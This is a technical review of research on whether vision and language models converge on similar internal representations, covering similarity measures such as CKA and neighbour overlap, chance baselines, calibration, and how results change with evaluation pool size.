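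Huh and colleagues also compared language models' similarity to DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels or captions, with their scores on two benchmarks. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose roughly linearly with similarity. Performance on the mathematics problems of GSM8K stayed low until similarity was fairly high, then rose steeply. The language models also differ in size and training data, so these correlations don't establish that similarity to a vision model makes a language model better at either task.

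*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) did not confirm the link with mathematics. The study compared 21 language models, including newer ones, with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and found no consistent correlation between similarity and GSM8K results. On the Wikipedia pairs, similarity had a moderate correlation of 0.46 with results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The correlation rose to 0.66 on DOCCI, a dataset with long, detailed human-written captions, and was still 0.59 after a model shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. The researchers suggest that clean, visually informative captions matter more for this trend than long ones, and that the similarity reflects factual knowledge about the world more than mathematical skill.

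The amount of detail in the captions affects the similarity score. Huh and colleagues had a language model summarize very detailed image captions to various lengths, and longer captions gave higher similarity. Herbst and colleagues found the same with DOCCI, although shortening the captions hardly changed which pairs of models were most similar. Since the images stayed the same, the difference in scores must come from the text.

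### From co-occurrence to a shared representation

Huh and colleagues' theory begins with an idealized world that consists of a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share an image or a caption. Two events co-occur if they happen within a fixed window of time.

A contrastive learner receives pairs of images. Some are positive pairs, whose events co-occurred, and the rest are negative pairs, which combine two images drawn independently. The learner has to judge which kind of pair it has received. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of images a and b, P(a) and P(b) the probabilities of the individual images, and π the share of pairs that are positive. The correct odds that a pair is positive are

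π P(a, b) / [(1 − π) P(a) P(b)].

Taking logarithms splits this into two terms:

log odds = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [π / (1 − π)].

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair.

The theory requires the learner to express its log odds as the dot product of the two images' vectors, f(a) and f(b). With enough data and perfect training, therefore,

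f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c,

where c is a constant.

A second learner can do the same with captions. Each event has one image and one caption, so two captions co-occur as often as the corresponding images and have the same PMI. The caption learner's dot products can therefore differ from the image learner's only by a constant. That constant cancels when the dot products are converted into distances, so the distance between any two events is the same for both learners. Both CKA and neighbour overlap would be 1.

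Not every table of numbers can be a table of dot products, so Huh and colleagues also had to show that suitable vectors exist. They proved this for worlds that are "smooth" enough, but their condition is very strict. For 1,000 equally likely events, it allows the PMI of different pairs to vary by only about 0.01 nats, unless different events almost never co-occur. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so suitable vectors may also exist in more realistic worlds.

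The theory covers one family of contrastive learners, but most language models learn to predict the next token. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that next-token prediction determines a representation, at best, up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change distances and neighbours, so even perfect training on this objective would not guarantee high CKA or neighbour overlap.

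Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted which pixel colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, converted the counts into pointwise mutual information (PMI), and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that distances matched the PMI as closely as possible. They did the same with the distances between 20 colour words in two language models. The arrangements were roughly alike and resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. This supports the theory in a small domain where images and words describe much the same thing.

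### Where the theory needs one-to-one observations

A small example shows what happens when different images have the same caption. Suppose greyhounds, poodles and racetracks each make up 5% of what a vision model sees. If greyhounds and racetracks were unrelated, a positive pair would consist of a greyhound and then a racetrack 0.25% of the time. If the actual figure is 2%, eight times as high, their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If poodles are unrelated to racetracks, their PMI is 0.

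Now suppose both breeds have the caption "a dog". This caption accounts for 10% of observations and co-occurs with a racetrack 2.25% of the time, against 0.5% by chance, which gives a PMI of log₂ 4.5 = 2.2 bits. The vision model has learned a PMI of 3 bits for greyhounds and 0 for poodles, while the language model has learned 2.2 for both. More training data would not remove the difference, because the captions don't distinguish the breeds.

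A single caption can fit many photographs, but Huh and colleagues say their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note that the Wikipedia test pairs each image with just one caption. They also found that the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the pool of possible neighbours grew to 15 million items.

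Balestriero and LeCun prove a related theorem for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These models learn to give similar vectors to both members of a positive pair, while another part of the objective prevents them from giving every input the same vector. Suppose each world state has exactly one image and one caption, no two states share either, and both models train on the same pairs of states. The models then solve the same problem and differ only in which input stands for each state. If the best solution is unique apart from rotation, the two representations must be rotated copies of each other. An extended version allows a state to have many images or captions, provided each one identifies the state completely.

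Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that many different representations may be optimal. If both members of a positive pair show the same state, and each state has only one image, the model compares an image with itself. Almost any representation satisfies that objective, so two perfectly trained models can have nothing in common. The theorem avoids this problem if positive pairs join different but related states, as its formal definition allows. But captions describe only part of an image, as both papers recognize, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments with real captions.

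Those experiments still provide evidence about what raises the score. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images, treating different descriptions of the same image as positive pairs. The model's overlap with DINOv2 on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 Wikipedia pairs was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. A model trained to predict the next token on the same descriptions reached 0.111. The choice of training pairs can therefore matter more than size or general capability. However, an image-captioning model had written many of the descriptions, so the text already contained some visual information.

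### PMI compares events, not networks

The PMI in this theory is not the mutual information between two networks. PMI(a, b) describes how two events are related in the data, and it has a value for every pair of events before anyone has trained a network. Averaging it over all positive pairs gives

I(Z; Z′) = Σ P(a, b) PMI(a, b),

where Z and Z′ are two co-occurring events and the sum covers all pairs. This is the number of bits that one event provides about another event nearby in time. The mutual information between two networks concerns their responses to the same event.

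The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between events and the information two networks share can be completely different. Suppose a world has 1,024 equally likely events that follow one another at random. The PMI is the same for every pair of different events, so co-occurrence provides no basis for placing any two of them closer together than any others. But two networks that give each event a distinct vector still share 10 bits of information.

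Huh and colleagues define "reality" narrowly in their theory, as the joint distribution of events. An "event" can be any label that links an image to its caption, and it needs no further physical meaning. Under this definition, the networks converge on the co-occurrence patterns in their data. Those patterns depend partly on what people choose to photograph and write about, so they may differ from the patterns in the world.

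Other researchers also question this third claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It argues that similarity alone doesn't determine what a representation is about, so a spurious correlation could be mistaken for a genuine representation of the world.

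### The limit set by shared information

Huh and colleagues point out that some information is specific to one modality. A description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which similarity is "capped by the mutual information between the input signals" and further limited by the models' capacity.

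They offer this idea as a starting point and do not derive a formula for the cap. The idea has to refer to images and captions in general, because in a fixed list of 1,024 distinct pairs, images and captions share the same 10 bits whether the captions have five words or a hundred. When all possible images are considered, a longer caption rules out more of them and so shares more information with the image it describes. The experiments with longer captions fit this idea, but they can't confirm a particular limit because neighbour overlap isn't measured in bits.

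Huh and colleagues add that the cap may not matter much in practice, because CLIP learns mainly what images and text share and still does well on many purely visual tasks. Alexei Efros, an AI researcher who has advised three of the paper's four authors, is less convinced. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people encounter is hard to translate from one form to another.

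Huh and colleagues list other limits. They had not seen the same degree of convergence in every field, and they mention robotics as an exception. Systems built for a narrow purpose may learn shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of the world. The paper also extends the hypothesis to similarities between networks and brains, for which the evidence is separate.

### What a score of 0.16 can mean

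The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model in the Wikipedia test was about 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity obscured by noise or poor similarity with major differences still to explain.

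Results for other models help to put the number in context. Herbst and colleagues found these scores on the Wikipedia pairs:

| Models compared | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B | 0.143 |
| The image and text encoders of SigLIP 2 | 0.079 |
| The image and text encoders of CLIP | 0.199 |
| Two vision models | up to 0.538 |
| Two language models | about 0.5 |

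CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together to match images with captions, as were SigLIP 2's, yet neither pair scored above 0.2. A low score on these short, noisy captions therefore doesn't rule out a useful correspondence between images and text. But scores within each modality were much higher, so separately trained vision and language models are still far less alike than two models of the same kind.

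A simple calculation shows how little agreement is enough for 0.16. Suppose the 1,024 inputs fall into 16 equal classes, such as portraits, maps and buildings, with 64 inputs in each. Both models place the classes far apart, so an input's ten nearest neighbours always come from the 63 other members of its class. Within each class, however, the two models arrange the inputs independently. Any neighbour chosen by one model then has a probability of 10/63 of being among the ten chosen by the other, and the expected overlap is

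10/63 = 0.16.

An input's class provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while identifying the input takes 10 bits. Models can therefore reach the highest score in the experiment by agreeing on a rough division into classes, even if they agree on nothing else about how the inputs are arranged. With 32 classes, the models would agree on one more bit, but the expected overlap would double to 10/31, or 0.32.

Very different arrangements can produce the same score. If 15% of the inputs had exactly the same neighbours in both models and the rest matched only by chance, the average score would also be about 0.16. These calculations show only which arrangements are consistent with the score.

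### Similar tests on other models

Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) also compared vision and language models, at about the same time as Huh and colleagues, using CKA. In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, they gave 5,000 images from the COCO dataset to DINOv2 and the captions to a language model trained to give related sentences similar vectors. CKA was 0.72 with the correct pairs and 0.01 after they shuffled all the pairs, so the high score depended on which caption went with which image.

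They also tested whether this similarity could be used to match images with captions. They gave their method 320 correct pairs, shuffled the captions of 500 other images and looked for the order that gave the highest CKA. The method matched 66% of the captions correctly for DINOv2, compared with 97% for CLIP's own image and text encoders. By Fano's inequality, 66% accuracy means that the matches provide at least 5 of the 9 bits needed to identify the right caption among 500. This is more informative than a similarity score alone because it sets a minimum on the information someone can recover from the two arrangements using the known pairs.

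Maniparambil and colleagues found that vision models trained on more data generally had a higher CKA with the language model. Among models trained on ImageNet, those trained with class labels scored higher than those trained on images alone. Class labels are a simple form of language, so a vision model trained with them is not a fully independent comparison.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended the hypothesis to networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. They built these networks for five simulated environments, including mazes and a rope. Each network combined a fixed vision model, which processed the images, with a trainable predictor of the next state. The vision models differed, but the predictors all had the same basic design.

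The researchers compared each predictor with one that used a small version of DINOv2. For predictors using two other transformers, SigLIP and MAE, neighbour overlap rose in most environments during the first ten rounds of training. Early in training, overlap was usually lower in the predictors than in the vision models, and then often rose again, so the predictors didn't simply inherit it. With longer training, it sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off. Predictors using a ResNet remained much less similar. The researchers attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet versions were also much worse at most of the tasks, so weak performance could also explain it.

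They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small connecting networks. A combination of the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors succeeded in 90% of trials in one maze and 62% in a harder environment with a wall. Another, with the first three layers from the MAE predictor and the last three from the DINOv2 predictor, succeeded in 74% of trials in the maze but only 2% in the wall environment.

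## Tests against randomly paired inputs

A similarity score between a vision model and a language model is evidence of shared structure only if it is higher than the score unrelated models would get. The random-pairing baseline is the average score after shuffling which caption belongs to which image. For neighbour overlap and CKA, this baseline is above zero, and for CKA it also varies from model to model. Larger models could therefore look more alike only because their baseline is higher. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues argued that this effect explains much of the apparent convergence in CKA and other global scores.

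### Why unrelated representations score above zero

The random-pairing baseline for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs. It does not depend on the layer or its width.

CKA's baseline comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, which contain each input's similarity to itself. Shuffling the inputs of one model rearranges its table, but the diagonal entries stay on the diagonal and still line up with those of the other model. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the sum of the products is the total of one diagonal times the total of the other, divided by n − 1. Dividing by CKA's usual denominator gives

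average CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1).

PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios, or effective dimensions, of the two layers. For a layer with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along its principal directions, PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². A layer that varies equally in 100 directions has an effective dimension of 100. If one of those directions has 100 times the variance of each of the others, the effective dimension falls to 3.9. Two layers with an effective dimension of 100 have a CKA baseline of 100/1,023, or about 0.10, ten times the baseline for neighbour overlap. In the pretrained models that *From Plato to Aristotle* covers, the baseline formula typically matched the average of the shuffled scores to within 0.1%.

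In the earlier four-point example, each model has an effective dimension of 1, so the CKA baseline is 1/3, the same as the baseline for neighbour overlap with k = 1.

The baseline can be very high when there are many neurons and few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) approximates the CKA between two tables of random numbers as P / (P + n + 1), where each table has n rows (inputs) and P columns (neurons). With 1,024 rows, this is about 0.11 for 128 columns, 0.50 for 1,024 columns and 0.89 for 8,192 columns. Trained layers usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so their baselines are lower than those of random tables of the same size.

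Width also inflates CKA when two models share information. Gröger and colleagues proved that for a simple pair of Gaussian representations with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers become wider, however weak the true similarity is. If CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, it is about 0.63 with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons.

In simulations with unrelated data, RSA stayed close to zero at every width because it correlates distances and has no diagonal entries to align. SVCCA scores were above zero but hardly changed with width.

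### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals, so its average over random pairings is exactly zero. With 1,024 inputs, it typically deviates from zero by about 0.0014.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA on brain data, where researchers often have thousands of measurements per image but only a few hundred images. They compared two image networks with recordings of people looking at photographs, then repeated the comparison with random numbers in place of the recordings, and again with the recordings shuffled among the photographs. Ordinary CKA was high even for the random numbers. For fMRI scans, it was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one, and for magnetic recordings (MEG) there was no difference. Debiased CKA was about zero for both the random and the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI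 and showed no similarity for MEG.

Ordinary CKA also rose from layer to layer in both networks, even when the recordings were shuffled. Without the shuffled comparison, a researcher could have taken this rise as evidence that later layers are more like the brain.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) proposes another correction, which also allows for dependence between neurons. Gröger and colleagues tested it on simulated data. When the two representations shared a signal, the corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. But the simulated neurons were independent, so the simulation did not match the situation the correction was designed for.

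### Choosing the best of many layers

Reporting the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, raises the chance level further. If the scores of unrelated models were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 4 scores would be about 1 standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 768 about 3.2. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

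Neighbouring layers in trained models are much alike, so searching extra layers adds few chances of a high score by luck. CKA is affected more by differences in the baseline, which is far higher for some layers than for others. In the LLaMA-1 language models, the average baseline with a set of vision models was between 0.05 and 0.08 at middle depth, but between 0.18 and 0.22 for the layer pair where it was highest. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that after shuffling, the best score over all layer pairs was on average only 0.00006 above the highest baseline of any single pair. A search through the layers could therefore find a high CKA just because it includes a layer with a large effective dimension.

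Neighbour overlap has the same baseline for every layer pair, and chance variation adds only a few thousandths, so chance can't explain the overlap of 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found.

### How the calibration works

Gröger and colleagues developed a correction that works for any score with a known maximum and also allows for the choice of layers. For two models, the steps are:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
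2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same new order for all its layers, so that each image is paired with a random caption.
3. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Sort the real result together with the shuffled ones, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
6. If the real result s is above the threshold, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ). Otherwise, it is zero.

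For example, with a raw CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. A raw score of 1 stays 1.

Each repetition of the random pairing has to include the search for the best layers. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result still left unrelated models with scores above zero.

The same shuffles provide a p-value, which is (1 + the number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles). With 500 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002. If the models are unrelated, the calibrated score will be above zero at most 5% of the time. This holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. If an evaluation set contains groups of related images, such as several frames from each video, the shuffles have to preserve those groups.

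In simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. The advantage of calibration is that it also works for scores that have no debiased version.

### The rerun and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They paired each of 17 vision transformers with each of 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, for 204 pairs of models. For each score, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language models' ranking by capability, before and after calibration.

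| Score | Correlation with capability, before | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Much of the trend disappeared from scores that depend on the whole arrangement of inputs, but it remained in scores that depend on neighbours. The same contrast appeared when video models were compared with language models, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only with the larger video models.

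They concluded that networks are converging only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to each other. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which also requires agreement on distances.

The models did show some global similarity. All 204 pairs scored significantly above random pairing on both CKA and neighbour overlap, most with the lowest possible p-value. The dispute is about whether global similarity grows with capability, and a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one.

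The researchers also argued that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. As evidence, they used RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel, which gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores of about zero. This is a weak test because such a narrow kernel makes almost every input similar only to itself. Both models' similarity tables are then nearly all zeros off the diagonal, so they contain little information about whether the models agree on distances.

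### The reply: calibration can remove a trend

In October 2026, Dai Shi and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the loss of the CKA trend may come from calibrating the highest score over many layers. They used the same vision models and Wikipedia pairs, but analyzed four families of language models separately. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between similarity and language-model size, averaged over the 17 vision models. This average is 1 if similarity always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

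Each cell gives the trend before and after calibration:

| Family | CKA, best layers | Debiased CKA, best layers | Neighbour overlap, best layers | CKA, middle layers | CKA, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (5 sizes) | 0.89 → −0.02 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 (3 sizes) | 0.68 → −0.85 | −0.38 → −0.38 | 0.41 → 0.38 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
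| OpenLLaMA (3 sizes) | 0.88 → 0.18 | 0.38 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.56 |
| Pythia (7 sizes) | 0.93 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.67 → 0.80 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend for the best layers in three model families but preserved it in Pythia. When the researchers chose the layers in advance, the calibrated trend stayed positive in all four families. Debiased CKA, which has a baseline of zero everywhere, hardly changed under calibration.

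For BLOOMZ, subtracting the threshold from the highest raw CKA leaves almost no change between the smallest and largest models. The highest raw CKA rose from 0.336 to 0.384, while the threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184. However, the best match was usually near the end of the language model, while the threshold typically came from the first two layers, where the baseline was highest. The best-matching layers had a much lower threshold of their own, between 0.107 and 0.121, and subtracting that instead gave a trend of 0.76.

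The high threshold is appropriate for testing whether a search through all the layers could have found such a score by chance. It is less suitable for measuring how similarity changes with size, because a change in the first two layers can cancel a real increase near the end.

This explanation doesn't work for LLaMA-1, where the best match and the highest baseline were both in late layers. Subtracting the best-matching layers' own threshold still gave a trend of −0.91. Between the 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the raw score by only 0.014. Debiased CKA for the best layers also fell with model size, even before calibration. For this family, the raw increase in the best CKA seems to come mainly from a rising baseline, as Gröger and colleagues suspected. Similarity still grew with size at middle depth and in the last layer, however.

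In Pythia, the raw score rose by about 0.024 each time the number of parameters doubled, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. Before the test, the researchers predicted that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but the trend fell by only 0.03. They were more successful at predicting the thresholds from the effective dimensions of the individual models.

How researchers prepare the activations can matter even more than calibration. With Huh and colleagues' clipping and scaling, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap after the average shuffled score was subtracted. Without the clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The unclipped CKA scores were only about 0.01 above the baseline, so the CKA reversal concerns small differences. But neighbour overlap also reversed, so its trend can depend on arbitrary choices even though its baseline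 is fixed.

Each of these trends is based on only a few models. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each, and three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend in either family has a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. The larger models in these two families are also deeper and wider, so it is hard to separate the effects of size, depth and width.

The two papers also disagree on some measurements. When Shi and colleagues pooled 187 pairs of models, calibration lowered CKA's correlation with capability from 0.50 to 0.40. Gröger and colleagues had found a larger fall, from 0.86 to 0.45. The papers used different collections of models, and only the earlier one included the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters. The results for debiased CKA are harder to reconcile. Calibration barely changed its correlation in the reply (0.37 before and 0.36 after) but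 removed it in the earlier paper (0.65 before and −0.01 after). Calibration should make little difference to debiased CKA, because its baseline is already zero. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, and it remains unsettled whether global similarity increases with capability.

### Another explanation for width

Wider models may also really be more alike. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (published in May 2026), a model represents an input roughly as a sum of directions, one for each attribute. A photograph of a dog on a beach might combine directions for "dog", "sand" and "sea". In a narrow layer these directions have to overlap, so two photographs can have similar representations even if they share no attributes. In a wider layer the directions can be closer to perpendicular, which reduces the overlap. Two wide models would then both follow the true pattern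 of shared attributes more closely.

To test this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation down into a small number of active features, on representations from 24 models. The feature directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models, but the raw representations of different inputs were not. This is evidence against the idea that a wider space simply makes everything more perpendicular.

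This account is compatible with a rising baseline, because a wider layer can have both a higher score under random pairing and more real similarity. Calibration removes only the part of the score that random pairing can reproduce, so an increase in shared structure should remain unless the threshold comes from different layers.

The same model of representations suggests why neighbours might match across networks when distances don't. Suppose two networks recognize the same attributes, but one gives more weight to animals and the other to scenery. Two photographs that share most of their attributes will be close together in both networks, while the distances between less similar photographs depend on the weights. The researchers proved a version of this for networks with little interference and noise. The proof assumes that both networks give substantial weight to every attribute that is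 present.

The study used the middle layer of every language model, which avoided the problem of choosing the best layer. For the vision, text-embedding and image–text models, it used the representation each model is designed to produce. The researchers then related the similarity of all 435 pairs of representations to the models' properties. Pairs of text representations were more similar than the other properties would predict, and pairs of one text and one image representation were less similar. Similarity was also higher when the less extensively trained model of a pair had seen more text or images. Many of these properties are correlated, so the analysis can't establish which of them causes the similarity. The study also included no model with more than 4 billion parameters.

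Subtracting each model's average representation increased neighbour overlap for every pair of models. Part of the difference between models is therefore a shift that is the same for every input.

### Why a score above chance is not a number of bits

Random pairing represents the case in which the two models' responses have zero mutual information across all possible inputs, meaning that one model's response can't be used to predict the other's. A score well above the baseline is evidence that the mutual information is greater than zero. For captions and photographs, mutual information above zero means that both models respond to something that links each caption to its photograph.

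Two models can pass the test with very little agreement. Suppose both divide 1,024 inputs into the same two groups of 512 and keep the groups far apart, but arrange the inputs within each group independently. The shared grouping provides one bit of information about each input. The expected neighbour overlap is 10/511, or 0.020, twice the baseline of 0.010. Shuffled scores would rarely differ from the baseline by more than a few thousandths, so 500 shuffles would almost certainly give the lowest possible p-value of 0.002. Most of the 204 real pairs had this p-value, and models that agreed on every neighbour would have it too.

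Using more inputs makes the test more sensitive without changing what the models share. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, the correlation between two models' sparse features was thousands of standard deviations above the average for shuffled inputs. That rules out chance, but the standard deviation measures how much the shuffled results vary and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bits of shared information.

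The calibrated score measures how far a result is above chance, but only on the scale of the original similarity score. A calibrated CKA of 0.25 doesn't mean that the models share a quarter of their information. Gröger and colleagues note that representational similarity has no true scale to check such a number against.

Two models can share information even when their calibrated score is zero. When Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero, although two such networks share all the information in the input if each gives different inputs different representations.

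## Tests that change the evaluation data or the relation compared

Shuffling the captions shows whether a score is above chance for one set of inputs, but not whether other inputs would give a similar score. Huh et al. and Gröger et al. both compared vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, with one caption per image, and based their positive findings mainly on ten neighbours per input. In 2026, Koepke et al. varied all of these conditions and concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

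### Ten neighbours out of 15 million

In a collection of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may have little in common with it. Two models can agree on these neighbours because the collection contains no better matches. In a larger collection, a vision model given a photograph of a car may match it to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches it to a caption about the same make seen from a different side. Both matches are good, but the measure counts them as a disagreement.

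Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and looked for their neighbours in larger pools, first a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The neighbours became closer. With a million pairs, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model DINOv2, and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

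With the largest pool, the overlap between these two models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when ten neighbours were compared, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when only one was. An overlap of 0.008 means about one shared neighbour for every 12 queries, which is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. But in the examples that Koepke and colleagues examined, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

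The overlap between models of the same modality was much more stable as the pool grew. With one neighbour, it stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for the 3-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. These are easy comparisons, because each pair comes from a single family. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained with different recipes, overlapped less, but their overlap was still much more stable than the overlap between images and text.

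Several other explanations for the drop in overlap failed. The overlap still fell when the researchers reselected the best layers for each pool size, used stronger models or models from other families, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words. It also fell when they compared a language model with a video model and with an audio model, using pools of up to 100,000 clips.

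The overlap stayed roughly constant when the number of neighbours grew with the pool, so that k was always 1% of n. The earlier illustration, in which two models agree only on 16 equal classes, predicts both results. Its expected overlap is about 16k/n, which is 0.16 at any size if k is 1% of n, but only 0.00001 for ten neighbours out of 15 million. The measured overlap of 0.008 is much higher than 0.00001, so the real models agree on more than 16 classes, although the near-duplicates account for some of the difference.

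The number of neighbours also affects the trend Huh and colleagues reported. With ten neighbours out of a million, stronger language models were no longer clearly more similar to DINOv2, but the trend returned with 10,000 neighbours, or 1% of the pool. Koepke and colleagues therefore think the original trend tracks coarse agreement. They make the same point about the "local" agreement that survived calibration in Gröger and colleagues' study, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%.

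### The reply: a larger pool measures a finer scale

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the fall comes at least partly from a change of scale. Suppose two maps of a country place every building with an error of a few hundred metres. They will mostly agree on which buildings are within 50 kilometres of a given house, but not on which ten are closest to it. Adding more buildings to both maps reduces their agreement on the ten closest, even though the maps are as accurate as before.

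The paper states this idea as a theorem. A boundary around each input separates its k nearest neighbours in the first model from all other inputs. The overlap falls when the second model moves some neighbours out across the boundary and brings other inputs in. If the inputs are independent, the expected number of replaced neighbours differs from the expected number of crossings by at most √(k/2), which is about 2.2 for ten neighbours. In a larger collection, the boundary is closer to the input, so smaller differences between the two models' distances are enough to cause a crossing.

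Shi and colleagues measured the effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. With ten neighbours, the median overlap for 15 pairs of a vision and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Some of this is a change in the chance level, which is 0.039 for the smallest set and 0.0006 for the largest. The rate of decline depended strongly on the models:

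| Models compared | Typical fall in overlap when the number of images doubles |
|---|---|
| Copies of one language model with different random seeds | 1% |
| Two vision models | 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | 33% |
| Random pairing | 50% |

A finer scale therefore lowers the score only when the models disagree at that scale. If it lowered every score, the copies of one language model would have shown a similar decline. Vision and language models disagree at that scale much more than two vision models do.

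The COCO results also confirm that the share of the collection matters more than the number of neighbours. When k was the same share of n, the median scores for 100 neighbours were within 4% of those for 10, while scores for a single neighbour differed by up to 19%. The researchers then replaced the language models with sentence encoders, which learn to give related sentences similar vectors. The scores for 10 and 100 neighbours were stable enough to meet criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. They also planned to test whether the theorem could predict the overlap in larger sets, but cancelled the test because their method of estimating the crossings failed preliminary checks.

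Using the vision models' last layer instead of a middle one raised the median overlap with language models from 0.043 to 0.144 for 1,024 images. The overlap still fell as the set grew, so a figure such as 0.008 depends on both the layer and the set of images.

Both papers find that vision and language models have a stable coarse similarity but agree only weakly about very close neighbours. They disagree about whether this weak agreement counts against convergence. Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale, so convergence to one representation requires fine agreement, which they did not find. Shi and colleagues reply that a test with ten neighbours out of 1,024 and one with ten out of a million measure different things, so a failure in the second doesn't invalidate a success in the first.

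The low fine-scale overlap is good evidence that today's vision and language models do not have the same representation. It is weaker evidence about whether they are converging on one, because convergence is a change over time. Koepke and colleagues' finding that the trend with capability faded when they used ten neighbours out of a million is more relevant, but they tested that trend with only one vision model. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring how similarity changes with model size at several values of k/n, which would show whether larger models agree more on close neighbours or only on broad groups.

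### Do newer language models continue the trend?

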